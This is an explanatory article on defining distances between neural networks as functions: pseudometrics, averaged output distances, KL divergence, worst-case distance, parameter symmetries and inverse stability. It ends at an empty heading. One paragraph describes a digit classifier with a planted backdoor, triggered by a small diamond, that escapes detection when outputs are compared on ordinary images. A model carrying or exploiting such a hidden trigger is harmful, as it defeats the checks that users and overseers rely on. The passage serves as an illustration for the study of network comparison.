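# Measuring the distance between neural networks as functions, and why agreement on a dataset does not settle behaviour elsewhere

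## Networks as functions, and what makes a number a distance

An artificial neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (weights and biases), that determine what it computes. The formula takes an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of measurements, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Large networks have billions of parameters. Training sets them through small, repeated corrections until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

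Knowing how much two trained networks differ is often useful. An engineer who shrinks a network to run on a phone wants the small version to behave like the large one. A researcher who trains the same design twice may want to know whether both runs produced the same result. One way to measure the difference is to compare the networks' parameters one by one. Grosse (2022), in the University of Toronto lecture course *Neural Net Training Dynamics*, calls this comparison not very meaningful because a network's outputs depend on its parameters in such a complicated way. The alternative is to compare the networks' outputs on the same inputs and express the difference as a single number, a distance between functions.

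### From parameters to a function

The network function is the map from every possible input to the output that a network with given parameters computes. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) describes a network design whose parameters have not been set as a map from parameters to functions, so each choice of parameters gives one function. Two networks compute different functions if their outputs differ on even one input. The possible inputs include those unrelated to the network's task. In Miani's example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs also returns an answer for a photograph of a pizza.

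A very small network shows why parameters and functions need separate names. It takes one number x and has two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight, adds a bias, replaces the result by zero if it is negative, and passes it on multiplied by an outgoing weight. Suppose the first unit has weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight −3. The network then computes

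f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1).

For x = 0.5 the output is 1, for x = 2 it is 4 − 3 = 1, and for x = 3 it is 6 − 6 = 0. Swapping the two units, each with its own three numbers, changes the parameter list from (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3) to (1, −1, −3, 1, 0, 2). As points in six-dimensional space, these lists are about 7.2 apart, which is far for numbers of this size. But the two networks give the same output for every x, because the output is a sum of two terms and their order doesn't matter.

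*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), uses swaps of this kind as its opening example. A layer of just ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls networks "functionally equivalent" only if their outputs coincide across the entire input domain. This standard is demanding because nobody can check a large network on every input one at a time.

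### Training, testing and chance

People can check a network on only a finite list of inputs. A training set is such a list, with each input paired with the output it should have. Miani's toy example is {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), (10, 100)}, which pairs four numbers with their squares. A loss is a rule that scores how bad one output is against its target, for instance by squaring the error. The empirical risk is the network's average loss on a finite dataset. A network that returns 1, 4, 9 and 98 on Miani's four inputs has squared errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4, so its empirical risk is 1.

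The hope is that the network will do well on future inputs, not just on four examples. Making this precise requires an input distribution, the probability distribution that determines how much each input counts in an average. The expected risk is the average loss over that distribution, with the correct output attached to each input. In most applications nobody can compute it directly, because only a sample from the distribution is available. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes training on labelled examples as empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the network with the lowest average loss on the sample. The textbook's reason for expecting this to work is the law of large numbers, by which the average over a large random sample tends towards the average over the distribution. The textbook refers to "some hope", and this caution is fair because the law covers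 a network fixed in advance, whereas training uses the sample to choose the network.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes choosing an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for a single trial shot and sending whoever shot best. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. Similarly, a network chosen for its performance on the training data may have done well by luck. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, which is set aside before training and used only afterwards to estimate the expected risk. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this is not always possible because data can be too scarce or expensive to set any aside, as in medicine.

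The training procedure also introduces randomness, because it starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same data and different seeds usually end with different parameters, and we need a distance to determine whether they also end with different functions.

### Four conditions

Mathematicians use the word "metric" for a distance that meets four conditions. Write d(a, b) for the distance between two objects a and b.

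1. The distance from an object to itself is zero: d(a, a) = 0.
2. The distance between two different objects is greater than zero.
3. The distance is symmetric: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
4. A detour is never shorter than the direct way: d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b). This is the triangle inequality.

In a city laid out as a grid of numbered avenues and streets, we can define the distance between two corners as the fewest blocks a pedestrian must walk. The corner of 2nd Avenue and 10th Street is 3 + 4 = 7 blocks from the corner of 5th Avenue and 14th Street. The distance from a corner to itself is zero, and any two different corners are at least one block apart. The walk back is as long as the walk out. A detour through 6th Avenue and 12th Street takes 6 + 3 = 9 blocks, and no detour brings the total below 7. Walking distance is a metric because it has these properties for every choice of corners.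 Driving distance may not be one, because one-way streets can make the trip out longer than the trip back.

Some common ways of comparing networks fail the symmetry requirement, as travel distances on one-way streets do. One uses linear regression to predict one network's internal activity from another's, and reports the share of variance explained, R². *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that the result depends on which network is being predicted.

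### Distance zero between different things

Suppose distance in the grid city counts avenues only. The corner of 2nd Avenue and 10th Street is then 3 away from the corner of 5th Avenue and 14th Street, but 0 away from the corner of 2nd Avenue and 40th Street, a walk of thirty blocks. This rule is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and gives zero from any corner to itself. It fails only the second condition, because it can also give zero between different corners. A distance that can be zero between different objects but meets the other conditions is called a pseudometric.

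Distances between networks are typically pseudometrics. Miani runs two parameter settings on every input in a dataset and defines the distance between them as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their outputs. This distance satisfies symmetry and the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for different parameters, so Miani calls it a "pseudo-distance". Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, work with classifiers, networks that output a label. They define the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they give different labels to an input drawn at random, and prove that it also satisfies symmetry and the triangle inequality but can be zero for different classifiers.

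Such a distance can be zero for two different reasons. The networks may compute the same function with different parameters, as when someone swaps hidden units. Or they may compute different functions that agree on the inputs used for the comparison, in which case the comparison has missed a difference in their behaviour. Miani distinguishes these cases, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

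Any pseudometric becomes a metric if we group objects at distance zero from each other into classes and treat each class as a single object. The classes don't overlap, because if a is at distance zero from b, and b from c, the triangle inequality puts a at distance zero from c. We define the distance between two classes as the distance between any member of one and any member of the other. The choice of member doesn't matter. If d(a, a′) = 0, then d(a, b) ≤ d(a, a′) + d(a′, b) = d(a′, b), and swapping a and a′ gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal. Different classes are never at distance zero, because their members would then belong to the same class, so the new distance is a metric. In the city, all the corners on 2nd Avenue become a single object, "2nd Avenue", and the distance between avenues is a metric.

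Wu and colleagues use this construction for their classifiers and prove that the result is a metric on the equivalence classes. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) applies the same reasoning to comparisons between networks with random outputs, and notes that a pseudometric "is easily associated to a proper metric" on classes.

Grouping networks that agree on the compared inputs into one class does not remove their differences elsewhere. In one of Miani's examples, a network has two parameters and computes f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, a straight line with slope θ₁ and height θ₂ at zero, and such networks are compared only at x = 1/3. Adding 3t to the slope and subtracting t from the height leaves the output at 1/3 unchanged for any number t. The parameters (0, 1), (3, 0) and (300, −99) therefore all fall into one class, since each gives the output 1 at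 x = 1/3. At x = 10, the three outputs are 1, 30 and 2,901.

Comparing these three at a second input as well would separate them, since two points determine a straight line. Miani states the general rule that adding inputs can split classes but never merge them. This is less reassuring for networks with many more parameters than a straight line has.

An average over an input distribution can cover infinitely many inputs, but only those to which the distribution gives weight. When the distance of Wu and colleagues is zero, the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree have probability zero under the chosen distribution, but the classifiers may still disagree on inputs the distribution does not cover. A distance above zero also depends on the distribution, so the distance between two networks is not fully specified until the distribution is given. In their toy example, one pair of six-parameter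 classifiers disagrees on about 14 per cent of inputs from a square region when inputs near the centre count for more, and on about 8 per cent when all parts of the square count equally.

### Divergences

Many networks output probabilities, which are most commonly compared using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, this is the average of log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, weighted by p. A divergence, in the usual sense, is a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only between identical objects, but it need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. The KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a metric or even a pseudometric.

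Suppose three networks forecast rain for tomorrow with probability 50, 90 and 99 per cent. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the first forecast to the second is 0.511, but from the second to the first it is 0.368, so it is not symmetric. It also violates the triangle inequality, because the divergence from the first forecast to the third is 1.614, while the two steps through the second add up to only 0.511 + 0.144 = 0.655. Grosse lists both failures and adds that they do no harm when the aim is to keep a training step from changing a network's outputs too much. That seems right, but they do matter to anyone who wants to chain comparisons, for example to conclude from two small divergences that a third must be small.

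On the second condition, a divergence is stricter than a pseudometric when comparing single forecasts, because it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. To compare whole networks, we average the divergence over a set of inputs. An average of zero then means that the networks' forecasts are the same on those inputs, but, as with squared differences, they may still differ on others.

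The gap between agreement on a dataset and agreement elsewhere matters in practice when someone deliberately exploits it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read house-number digits and planted a backdoor in it, a hidden rule that makes it classify any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images does not reveal the rule, because none of those images carries the diamond. Two networks can therefore be at distance zero on the inputs compared and still behave differently on others.

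## Averaging the difference between outputs over a set of inputs

Most distances between network functions follow one recipe. Choose an input distribution, choose a rule that turns two outputs into a number, run both networks on the same inputs, and average the numbers. In Grosse's notation, lightly adapted, this is

d(f, g) = E[ρ(f(x), g(x))],

where f and g are the network functions, ρ is the rule for comparing two outputs, and E is the average over inputs x from the input distribution. In practice people average over a probe set, a finite list of inputs x₁, …, x_N on which they run both networks. Three choices of ρ account for most of the distances in use.

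### L2 function distance

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, square the difference between the two outputs and average the squares. The L2 function distance is the square root of that average:

d₂(f, g) = √( E[ |f(x) − g(x)|² ] ).

If the output is a list of numbers, |f(x) − g(x)| is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Suppose two networks differ by 2 on one of four inputs and agree on the other three. The squared differences are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1, so the distance is 1. Two networks that differ by 1 on all four inputs are also at distance 1. In their experiments, Benjamin and colleagues generally needed only a few hundred inputs to estimate the distance to within a few per cent.

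The L2 function distance is a pseudometric, and so is Miani's distance, which sums the squares instead of averaging them. Without the square root, the L2 function distance would violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three networks always output 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance between the first and third is 4, which is more than the sum of the other two squared distances, 1 + 1.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as the output. Many classifiers compute raw scores, called logits, and convert them into probabilities. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report that researchers have applied a close relative of the L2 function distance to both. The choice can reverse which of two differences is larger. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds. Raising a probability from 0.5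 to 0.6 changes it by 0.1 and the log-odds by 0.41, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by only 0.009 but the log-odds by 2.31.

### Disagreement rate

For classifiers, the simplest rule gives 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The average is the disagreement rate:

d_dis(f, g) = Pr[ label of f(x) ≠ label of g(x) ].

Wu and colleagues proved that this distance is a pseudometric. It is also called "churn" or "jitter". *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses it on a test set to measure how consistent a training method is from run to run.

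The disagreement rate satisfies the triangle inequality because, whenever f and g label an input differently, a third classifier can match at most one of them and so must disagree with f, g or both.

The networks' accuracy limits how large or small the disagreement rate can be. If one classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and another on 8 per cent, they disagree on at least 3 per cent, when the second makes all the same mistakes as the first, and on at most 13 per cent, when they never err on the same input. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version of the rate rescaled so that the lower limit becomes 0 and the upper limit becomes 1. A disagreement rate of 7 per cent would become (7 − 3)/(13 − 3) = 0.4. Without such an adjustment, a low rate between two accurate classifiers may mostly reflect their accuracy.

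Chance can also produce a low disagreement rate. Two useless tests for a rare disease, each returning "healthy" at random 99 per cent of the time, would disagree on only 1.98 per cent of patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement rate divided by the rate expected by chance. Here it is 1 − 1.98/1.98 = 0, which means the tests agree no more than chance would predict.

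### Average KL divergence

When networks output probabilities, ρ is often the KL divergence. Write p_x and q_x for the distributions that f and g give for the input x. Then

d_KL(f ‖ g) = E[ Σ_v p_x(v) · log( p_x(v) / q_x(v) ) ],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes v. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the outcomes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, use this average to compare language models that differ only in their seed.

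The forecasts of 90 and 50 per cent rain from the previous section show where the asymmetry comes from. As distributions over rain and no rain they are p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5). In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms,

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37,

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51.

The forecasts differ most, by a factor of five, on the chance of a dry day. That factor has a weight of 0.1 in the upper line and 0.5 in the lower one. If the chance of a dry day were zero under p, KL(q ‖ p) would be infinite, while KL(p ‖ q) would be 0.69. A single input of this kind makes the average of KL(q ‖ p) over the set infinite.

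Like the KL divergence between single forecasts, the average is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it is not a pseudometric. Anyone who reports it has to choose which network's distribution to put first. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compares language models with compressed copies of themselves, and puts the original model's distribution first because the question is how far compression disturbs the original's decisions. Where neither network is the original, a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. For the rain forecasts, the midpoint is (0.7, 0.3) and the result is 0.10 nats in either order.

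### What each measure leaves out

Three hypothetical networks each output the probability that an image shows a cat, and label the image "cat" when that probability is above 0.5. On every image, network A outputs 0.51, B outputs 0.49 and C outputs 0.99.

| Pair | Disagreement rate | L2 function distance | Average KL divergence from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0.02 | 0.0008 nats |
| A and C | 0% | 0.48 | 1.57 nats |

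The disagreement rate between A and B is the maximum possible, and between A and C it is zero. A is close to B and far from C by both L2 function distance and KL divergence. The disagreement rate does not measure changes in confidence that leave the label unchanged, which is a serious omission if someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide which images a person should check. The other two measures do include these changes, but neither depends on where the threshold for a label lies.

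The measures are partly related, because total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities) limits changes of label. Felicio proves that if the original model's top choice leads the runner-up by a margin δ, a different top choice requires a total variation of at least δ/2. An input with a lead of 0.4 therefore keeps its top choice if the total variation is below 0.2. For any h above zero, the disagreement rate is then at most the share of inputs with a lead below h, plus 2/h times the average total variation. If 5 per cent of inputs have a lead below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 5 + 10 = 15 per cent of labels change. The disagreement rates of real compressed models are far below this limit, at a median of 16 per cent of it.

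An average also does not show how the difference is spread over the inputs. Suppose the KL divergence between two language models is 0.04 nats at each of 100 positions in a text, while another pair has a divergence of 4 nats at one position and none at the other 99. Both averages are 0.04, but the second pair can disagree about the top token at only one position, whereas the first may disagree at several positions where the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Felicio found this effect in a study of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The disagreement rate grew roughly with the square root of the average KL divergence, but the ratio of the disagreement rate to that square root varied fourfold across models and texts. The ratio was low on school mathematics problems, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the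 divergence. Average total variation tracked the disagreement rate much more closely, with a median ratio of 1.05.

Some researchers instead compare two language models by correlating their surprisals over a set of tokens. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next. Fehlauer and colleagues give two cases in which this correlation misleads. Two untrained models both output the uniform distribution plus a little noise. Their outputs are almost the same, but the noise is unrelated, so the correlation is near zero. The opposite error arises with two models that ignore context and differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution. Halving the temperature turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). Each surprisal in the sharper model is a fixed multiple of the original plus a constant, so the correlation is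 perfect even though the probabilities have changed. KL divergence is close to zero for the untrained pair and above zero for the pair with different temperatures, as it should be.

### The largest difference instead of the average

The average difference between two networks can be tiny even when their outputs differ greatly on one input. Suppose two networks agree exactly except on one input in a million, where their outputs differ by 1. Their L2 function distance is 0.001. If the networks control a drug dose, that one input may matter more than the average.

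The worst-case distance replaces the average with a maximum. For a region C of inputs,

d_max(f, g) = the largest value of ρ(f(x), g(x)) over all x in C.

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) use it in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* to compare a new model with a reference model already regarded as safe, such as an established medical risk score or a regulator-approved device. Their region, which they call the certification set, should include every input the model might conceivably receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The region can also extend beyond the training data, for instance to women when the model was trained on data from men.

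If ρ is a metric on outputs, the worst-case distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It is zero only when the two functions agree everywhere in C, so it is a metric on functions if C contains every possible input and a pseudometric otherwise. No average of ρ over inputs in C can exceed the worst-case distance, but a small average limits it only weakly. On a probe set of N inputs, the largest difference can be up to √N times the L2 function distance, so a distance of 0.01 on 1,000 inputs allows a difference of 0.32 on one of them.

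Taking the maximum has drawbacks. If only labels are compared, the worst-case distance is 1 whenever the classifiers disagree on at least one input in the region, so Wei and colleagues compare scores or probabilities instead. They also warn that a large distance is not necessarily a sign of danger, because the new model may have learned a useful pattern that the reference lacks. They treat the input where the maximum occurs as something to investigate. Finding that input is easy for some simple kinds of model but hard for neural networks.

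### The input distribution is part of the definition

Notation in learning theory often shows the dependence on inputs. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) writes the disagreement rate as d_D, where the subscript D is the input distribution. Reports on trained networks often omit the subscript and give only a percentage, which then looks as if it depends only on the two networks.

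A small example shows how much the subscript matters. Two classifiers sort pictures of toys into balls and cubes. In the pictures their makers collected, nearly all balls are red and nearly all cubes are blue. One classifier has learned to go by shape, and the other by colour. They agree on every red ball and blue cube, but disagree on every blue ball and red cube.

If 10 pictures in a probe set of 1,000 show a blue ball or a red cube, the disagreement rate is 1 per cent. If 500 do, the rate is 50 per cent, even though the classifiers are the same. In general, if such pictures have a total weight w in the input distribution, the disagreement rate is w, so choosing different pictures can produce any rate from 0 to 100 per cent. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the L2 function distance is √w, which is 0.1 for the first probe set and 0.71 for the second.

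Both 1 and 50 per cent are correct, but for different sets of inputs. A shop whose stock looks like the original collection can expect the two classifiers to differ on about one toy in a hundred, while a shop that has just ordered a batch in mixed colours can expect a rate closer to half. If the probe set contains no blue balls or red cubes, the disagreement rate is zero. Inputs with no weight in the distribution don't affect the rate, and a larger sample from the same distribution makes the estimate more precise without adding the missing pictures.

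Benjamin and colleagues average their distance over the distribution of the data, not over all possible inputs. Giving every possible image the same weight would mean choosing each pixel at random, which almost never produces a picture of anything, so the distance would describe how two networks respond to random noise. Averaging over the data is reasonable for studying how networks learn a task, but it ties the result to that data. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy to classify, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to increase the differences between networks.

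### Whether a distance needs a purpose

If the inputs and the rule for comparing outputs both affect the result, someone has to choose them, because the two functions do not determine either. This suggests that a distance between networks can be right only for a particular purpose.

Counting the properties that two functions share does not avoid the need to choose, because every pair of different functions shares the same number if all properties count equally. Take three different classifiers, A, B and C, and let a property be any way of picking out some, all or none of them. There are eight such properties. A and B share exactly two, the one that picks out only A and B and the one that picks out all three. The same holds for A and C, and for B and C. No pair is more alike than another until someone decides that certain properties matter more.

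Many people choose among compressed copies of a language model by looking for the lowest KL divergence from the original, but this can be a poor guide. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another. Over each full set, a higher divergence went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. But badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the copies close to the original, the ones people would consider using, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

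Their explanation is a piece of arithmetic. On a test of N questions, let V be the number on which exactly one of the two models is right, and let s be the share of those that the compressed copy gets right. Then

score of the copy = score of the original + V·(2s − 1)/N.

With N = 1,000 and V = 60, the copy's score is 6 points lower if s = 0, unchanged if s = 0.5 and 6 points higher if s = 1. KL divergence tracks V fairly well but is little help in estimating s. Felicio reports an extreme case in which two methods of compressing the same model produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same disagreement rate on a set of mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

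The same distances are the better choice for checking whether a compressed model still behaves like the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) assumes that users want it to. Accuracy doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed, because answers that change from right to wrong roughly balance those that change from wrong to right. The paper therefore recommends KL divergence and the share of changed answers.

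The best reply to the argument is that some distances are strong enough to serve every purpose, so nobody has to specify what the networks are for. If the total variation distance between two networks' outputs is at most 0.01 on every possible input, then their average scores differ by at most 0.01 for any input distribution and any way of scoring an output between 0 and 1.

This is correct, but it helps only with networks that are nearly identical. The toy classifiers are at the maximum worst-case distance if the region includes even one blue ball, and so is any other pair that gives opposite answers with full confidence on a single input. The distance is the same whether two networks disagree this way on one strange picture or on every picture. Even when the distance is small, the labels can differ wherever two options are almost tied, and over an answer of 500 tokens, a total variation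 of 0.01 per token leaves almost no guarantee that the whole answers match. For most pairs of trained networks, then, the choice of distance still depends on the use.

Once the use is clear, people can test which distance suits it. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a large model keeps those it agrees with, so the share of accepted tokens determines much of the gain in speed. Felicio measured average total variation and KL divergence between drafts and large models, and used each to predict that share when both models always pick their top token. Predictions from total variation were off by 1.1 to 2.4 per cent on average. Those from KL divergence were off by 2.5 to 5.1 per cent on mathematics problems and by about 18 to 22 per cent on computer code. But for ranking compressed copies of one model on one body of text, KL divergence did almost as well as total variation.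 Among pairs of copies whose disagreement rates differed by at least a tenth, it put only 0.2 per cent in the wrong order.

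## How distance between parameters relates to distance between functions

The straight-line distance between two networks' parameters is easy to compute and requires no inputs or choice of input distribution. But it can be a very poor substitute for the distance between their functions, because the two distances don't always rise and fall together. A classifier with six parameters shows this.

### Six parameters and two labels

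Wu and colleagues use a network that takes two numbers and returns two scores, one for each label. The label with the higher score wins, and the network guesses at random if the scores are equal. The parameters are four weights and two biases, and the three settings compared are

w₁ = (0.8, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 1),

w₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1.1, 1),

w₃ = (−2, 1, 1, 1, −1.9, 1).

Only the first and fifth numbers differ. The inputs come from a square that runs from −3 to 3 in each direction, and follow either a uniform distribution or a truncated Gaussian, which gives more weight to inputs near the centre.

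| Pair | Parameter distance | Disagreement rate, truncated Gaussian | Disagreement rate, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 0.283 | 85.13% | 91.18% |
| w₁ and w₃ | 3.959 | 13.95% | 8.28% |
| w₂ and w₃ | 4.243 | 84.82% | 91.96% |

In parameter space, w₁ is fourteen times closer to w₂ than to w₃, but under the truncated Gaussian it disagrees with w₂ about six times as often as with w₃.

This happens because the two scores tie on every input when all six parameters equal 1. Both w₁ and w₂ are close to that setting, at distances of 0.22 and 0.10, and near a tie a small change can decide which score is higher. Wu and colleagues plot the first and fifth parameters on a plane, with the tie at (1, 1), and find that settings with the same labels form a ray starting there. The labels therefore depend on the direction from the tie, not the distance. The directions from (1, 1) to w₁ and w₃ differ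 by about 17 degrees, while those to w₁ and w₂ differ by about 117 degrees.

Exact ties of this kind are rare. For networks with strictly increasing activation functions and inputs spread smoothly over a bounded region, Wu and colleagues prove that the parameter settings that produce ties on a positive share of inputs have zero volume in parameter space. Everywhere else, the disagreement rate changes continuously with the parameters. But continuity does not limit how fast the rate changes, and w₁ and w₂ are both settings without ties.

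### Different parameters for the same function

Parameters can also be far apart when the functions are identical. One example is the two-unit network from the first section,

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1),

which computes the same function after someone swaps its hidden units. A change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged is called a symmetry, and a reordering of hidden units is a permutation symmetry.

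ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, also have rescaling symmetries. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the two changes cancel. In the two-unit network, we can raise the first unit's incoming weight from 1 to 1,000 and lower its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.002. Every output stays the same, but the parameters move by about 999. A larger c would move them further, so no parameter distance is large enough to prove that two functions differ.

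In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) study symmetries other than permutations and rescalings. One source of them is a unit that never switches on. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only inputs that are zero or positive, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero. Small changes to those weights then do not change the network's function.

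A weight can also change without affecting the function when it connects two units in consecutive layers that are never on together. Suppose the first layer computes u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and a unit in the second layer computes max(0, v − 5u). When x is positive, v is zero and −5u is negative, so the second-layer unit outputs zero. When x is negative, u is zero, so the weight −5 multiplies zero. Replacing −5 with −50 therefore leaves the function unchanged.

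Permutations and rescalings are the same for every network of a given design, so a researcher can try to correct for them, for instance by matching the units of two networks before subtracting their parameters. Hidden symmetries are harder to correct for because they vary from one parameter setting to another. Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a positive-volume set of parameter settings without hidden symmetries. In their experiments on networks with random starting parameters, the probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as networks became deeper, and rose towards one as the layers and the input became wider together.

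### Close parameters give close functions, up to a constant

One general guarantee does run from parameters to functions. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the map from parameters to functions is locally Lipschitz for all the usual activation functions. In practice this means that if we limit the size of the parameters θ and θ′ and consider only a bounded region of inputs x, there is a constant K with

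largest |f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ K·‖θ − θ′‖.

A network with parameters θ computes the function f_θ. Halving the parameter distance ‖θ − θ′‖ halves the upper bound on the worst-case distance between f_θ and f_θ′.

The difficulty is that K must be large enough to cover the most sensitive network in the set. Take a chain of 20 layers with one weight each and no activation functions, so that the output is x times the product of the weights. If every weight is 2, raising one of them by 0.001 changes the output at x = 1 by 0.001·2¹⁹, or about 524. If every weight is 0.5, the same step changes the output by about two billionths. A constant that covers both networks must be at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the bound allows the second network's output to change by about 524 as well.

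The bound also applies to scores, not labels, so the six-parameter example does not contradict it. When the scores are nearly tied, a small change in them can reverse most of the labels.

### Close functions can require distant parameters

The simplest converse, that close functions have close parameters, is false because symmetries let distant parameters compute the same function. But suppose a network with parameters θ computes f_θ, and another function g is close to f_θ. We can still ask whether some choice of parameters near θ computes g.

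Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, make this precise. They call the map from parameters to functions inverse stable if there are positive constants s and α such that, for every θ and every g that the design can compute, some parameters φ compute g and satisfy

largest change in any one parameter from θ to φ ≤ s·d(g, f_θ)^α,

where d is the chosen distance between functions.

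Petersen and colleagues prove that inverse stability fails when d is the worst-case distance. The theorem covers networks with at least one hidden layer, at least three units in the first hidden layer, and any activation function that is Lipschitz and not a straight line. For every such design, there is a sequence of functions that shrink towards zero everywhere in a bounded region, while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit. Setting every parameter to zero computes the zero function itself.

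A one-input version of an example from Berner and colleagues shows how this happens. For a whole number k, let

g(x) = k·max(0, kx) − k·max(0, kx − 1/k²).

This function is zero for negative x, rises steeply just after zero, and then stays at 1/k. With k = 10, it rises from 0 to 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, so its slope is 100 in that interval. A ReLU unit can change the slope by at most the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. In a network with two hidden units, each of the two corners of g needs its own unit, so that product must be 100 and one of the weights must be at least 10. With k = 1,000, the function never exceeds 0.001, but some weight must be at least 1,000. As k grows, the functions approach zero while their parameters move further from the all-zero setting, however the units are swapped or rescaled.

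The L2 function distance is never larger than the worst-case distance, so inverse stability fails for it too. Petersen and colleagues suggest that this could slow training. A network can reach a very small error while its parameters are still far from the best ones, and because small errors tend to produce small corrections, the parameters may take a long time to reach their best values.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

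The steep climb in this example shows up in the function's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes in each input direction. Berner and colleagues therefore compare the gradients of two functions as well as their outputs, so the distance between the functions is at least the largest difference between their gradients. By this measure, the function with k = 10 is at least 100 away from the zero function and the one with k = 1,000 is at least a million away, so neither counts as close to it.

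A small change in the function a network computes can require a large change in its parameters. Suppose a network's only hidden unit has an incoming weight of 5 on the first input and an outgoing weight of 0, so the network computes zero. To compute a function that slopes slightly along the second input alone, the network must reduce the weight on the first input to 0, a change of 5 however slight the slope. Two units pointing in the same direction cause a similar problem, because one of them may have to turn to produce a small slope in a new direction. Units pointing in opposite directions also cause trouble, because they can cancel each other out.

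Berner and colleagues rule out these cases with three conditions on ReLU networks that have one hidden layer and no biases:

1. Each unit's largest incoming weight equals its largest outgoing weight in absolute value.
2. No two active units point in the same direction.
3. The weights on the last two inputs are positive for every unit, so no two units can point in opposite directions.

The first two conditions don't reduce the set of functions, since we can rescale units and merge those that point the same way. The third does reduce it, but adding one hidden unit and two extra inputs, fixed at 1 and −1, recovers every function of the original design. Under these conditions, some parameters φ for g satisfy

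largest change in any one parameter ≤ 4·√(largest difference in gradient).

If the gradients differ by at most 0.0001, then suitable parameters exist within 0.04. The square root weakens the guarantee, because making the limit on the parameters ten times smaller requires gradients a hundred times closer.

The result matters for training because, under inverse stability, parameters that are the best within some radius in parameter space also compute the best function within some radius in function space. Without inverse stability, this can fail. In one of the paper's examples, a network with a single hidden unit outputs zero for every input, and changing its parameters by less than 0.5 each never lowers its loss. Yet functions arbitrarily close to zero, in both output and gradient, have a lower loss, so the network is stuck only because of how its parameters represent the function.

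The theorem is of limited use for comparing two trained networks. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it requires their gradients to be close everywhere, which nobody can verify on a probe set. The comparison even includes inputs that never occur, because the two extra inputs can take values other than 1 and −1.

### What happens during training

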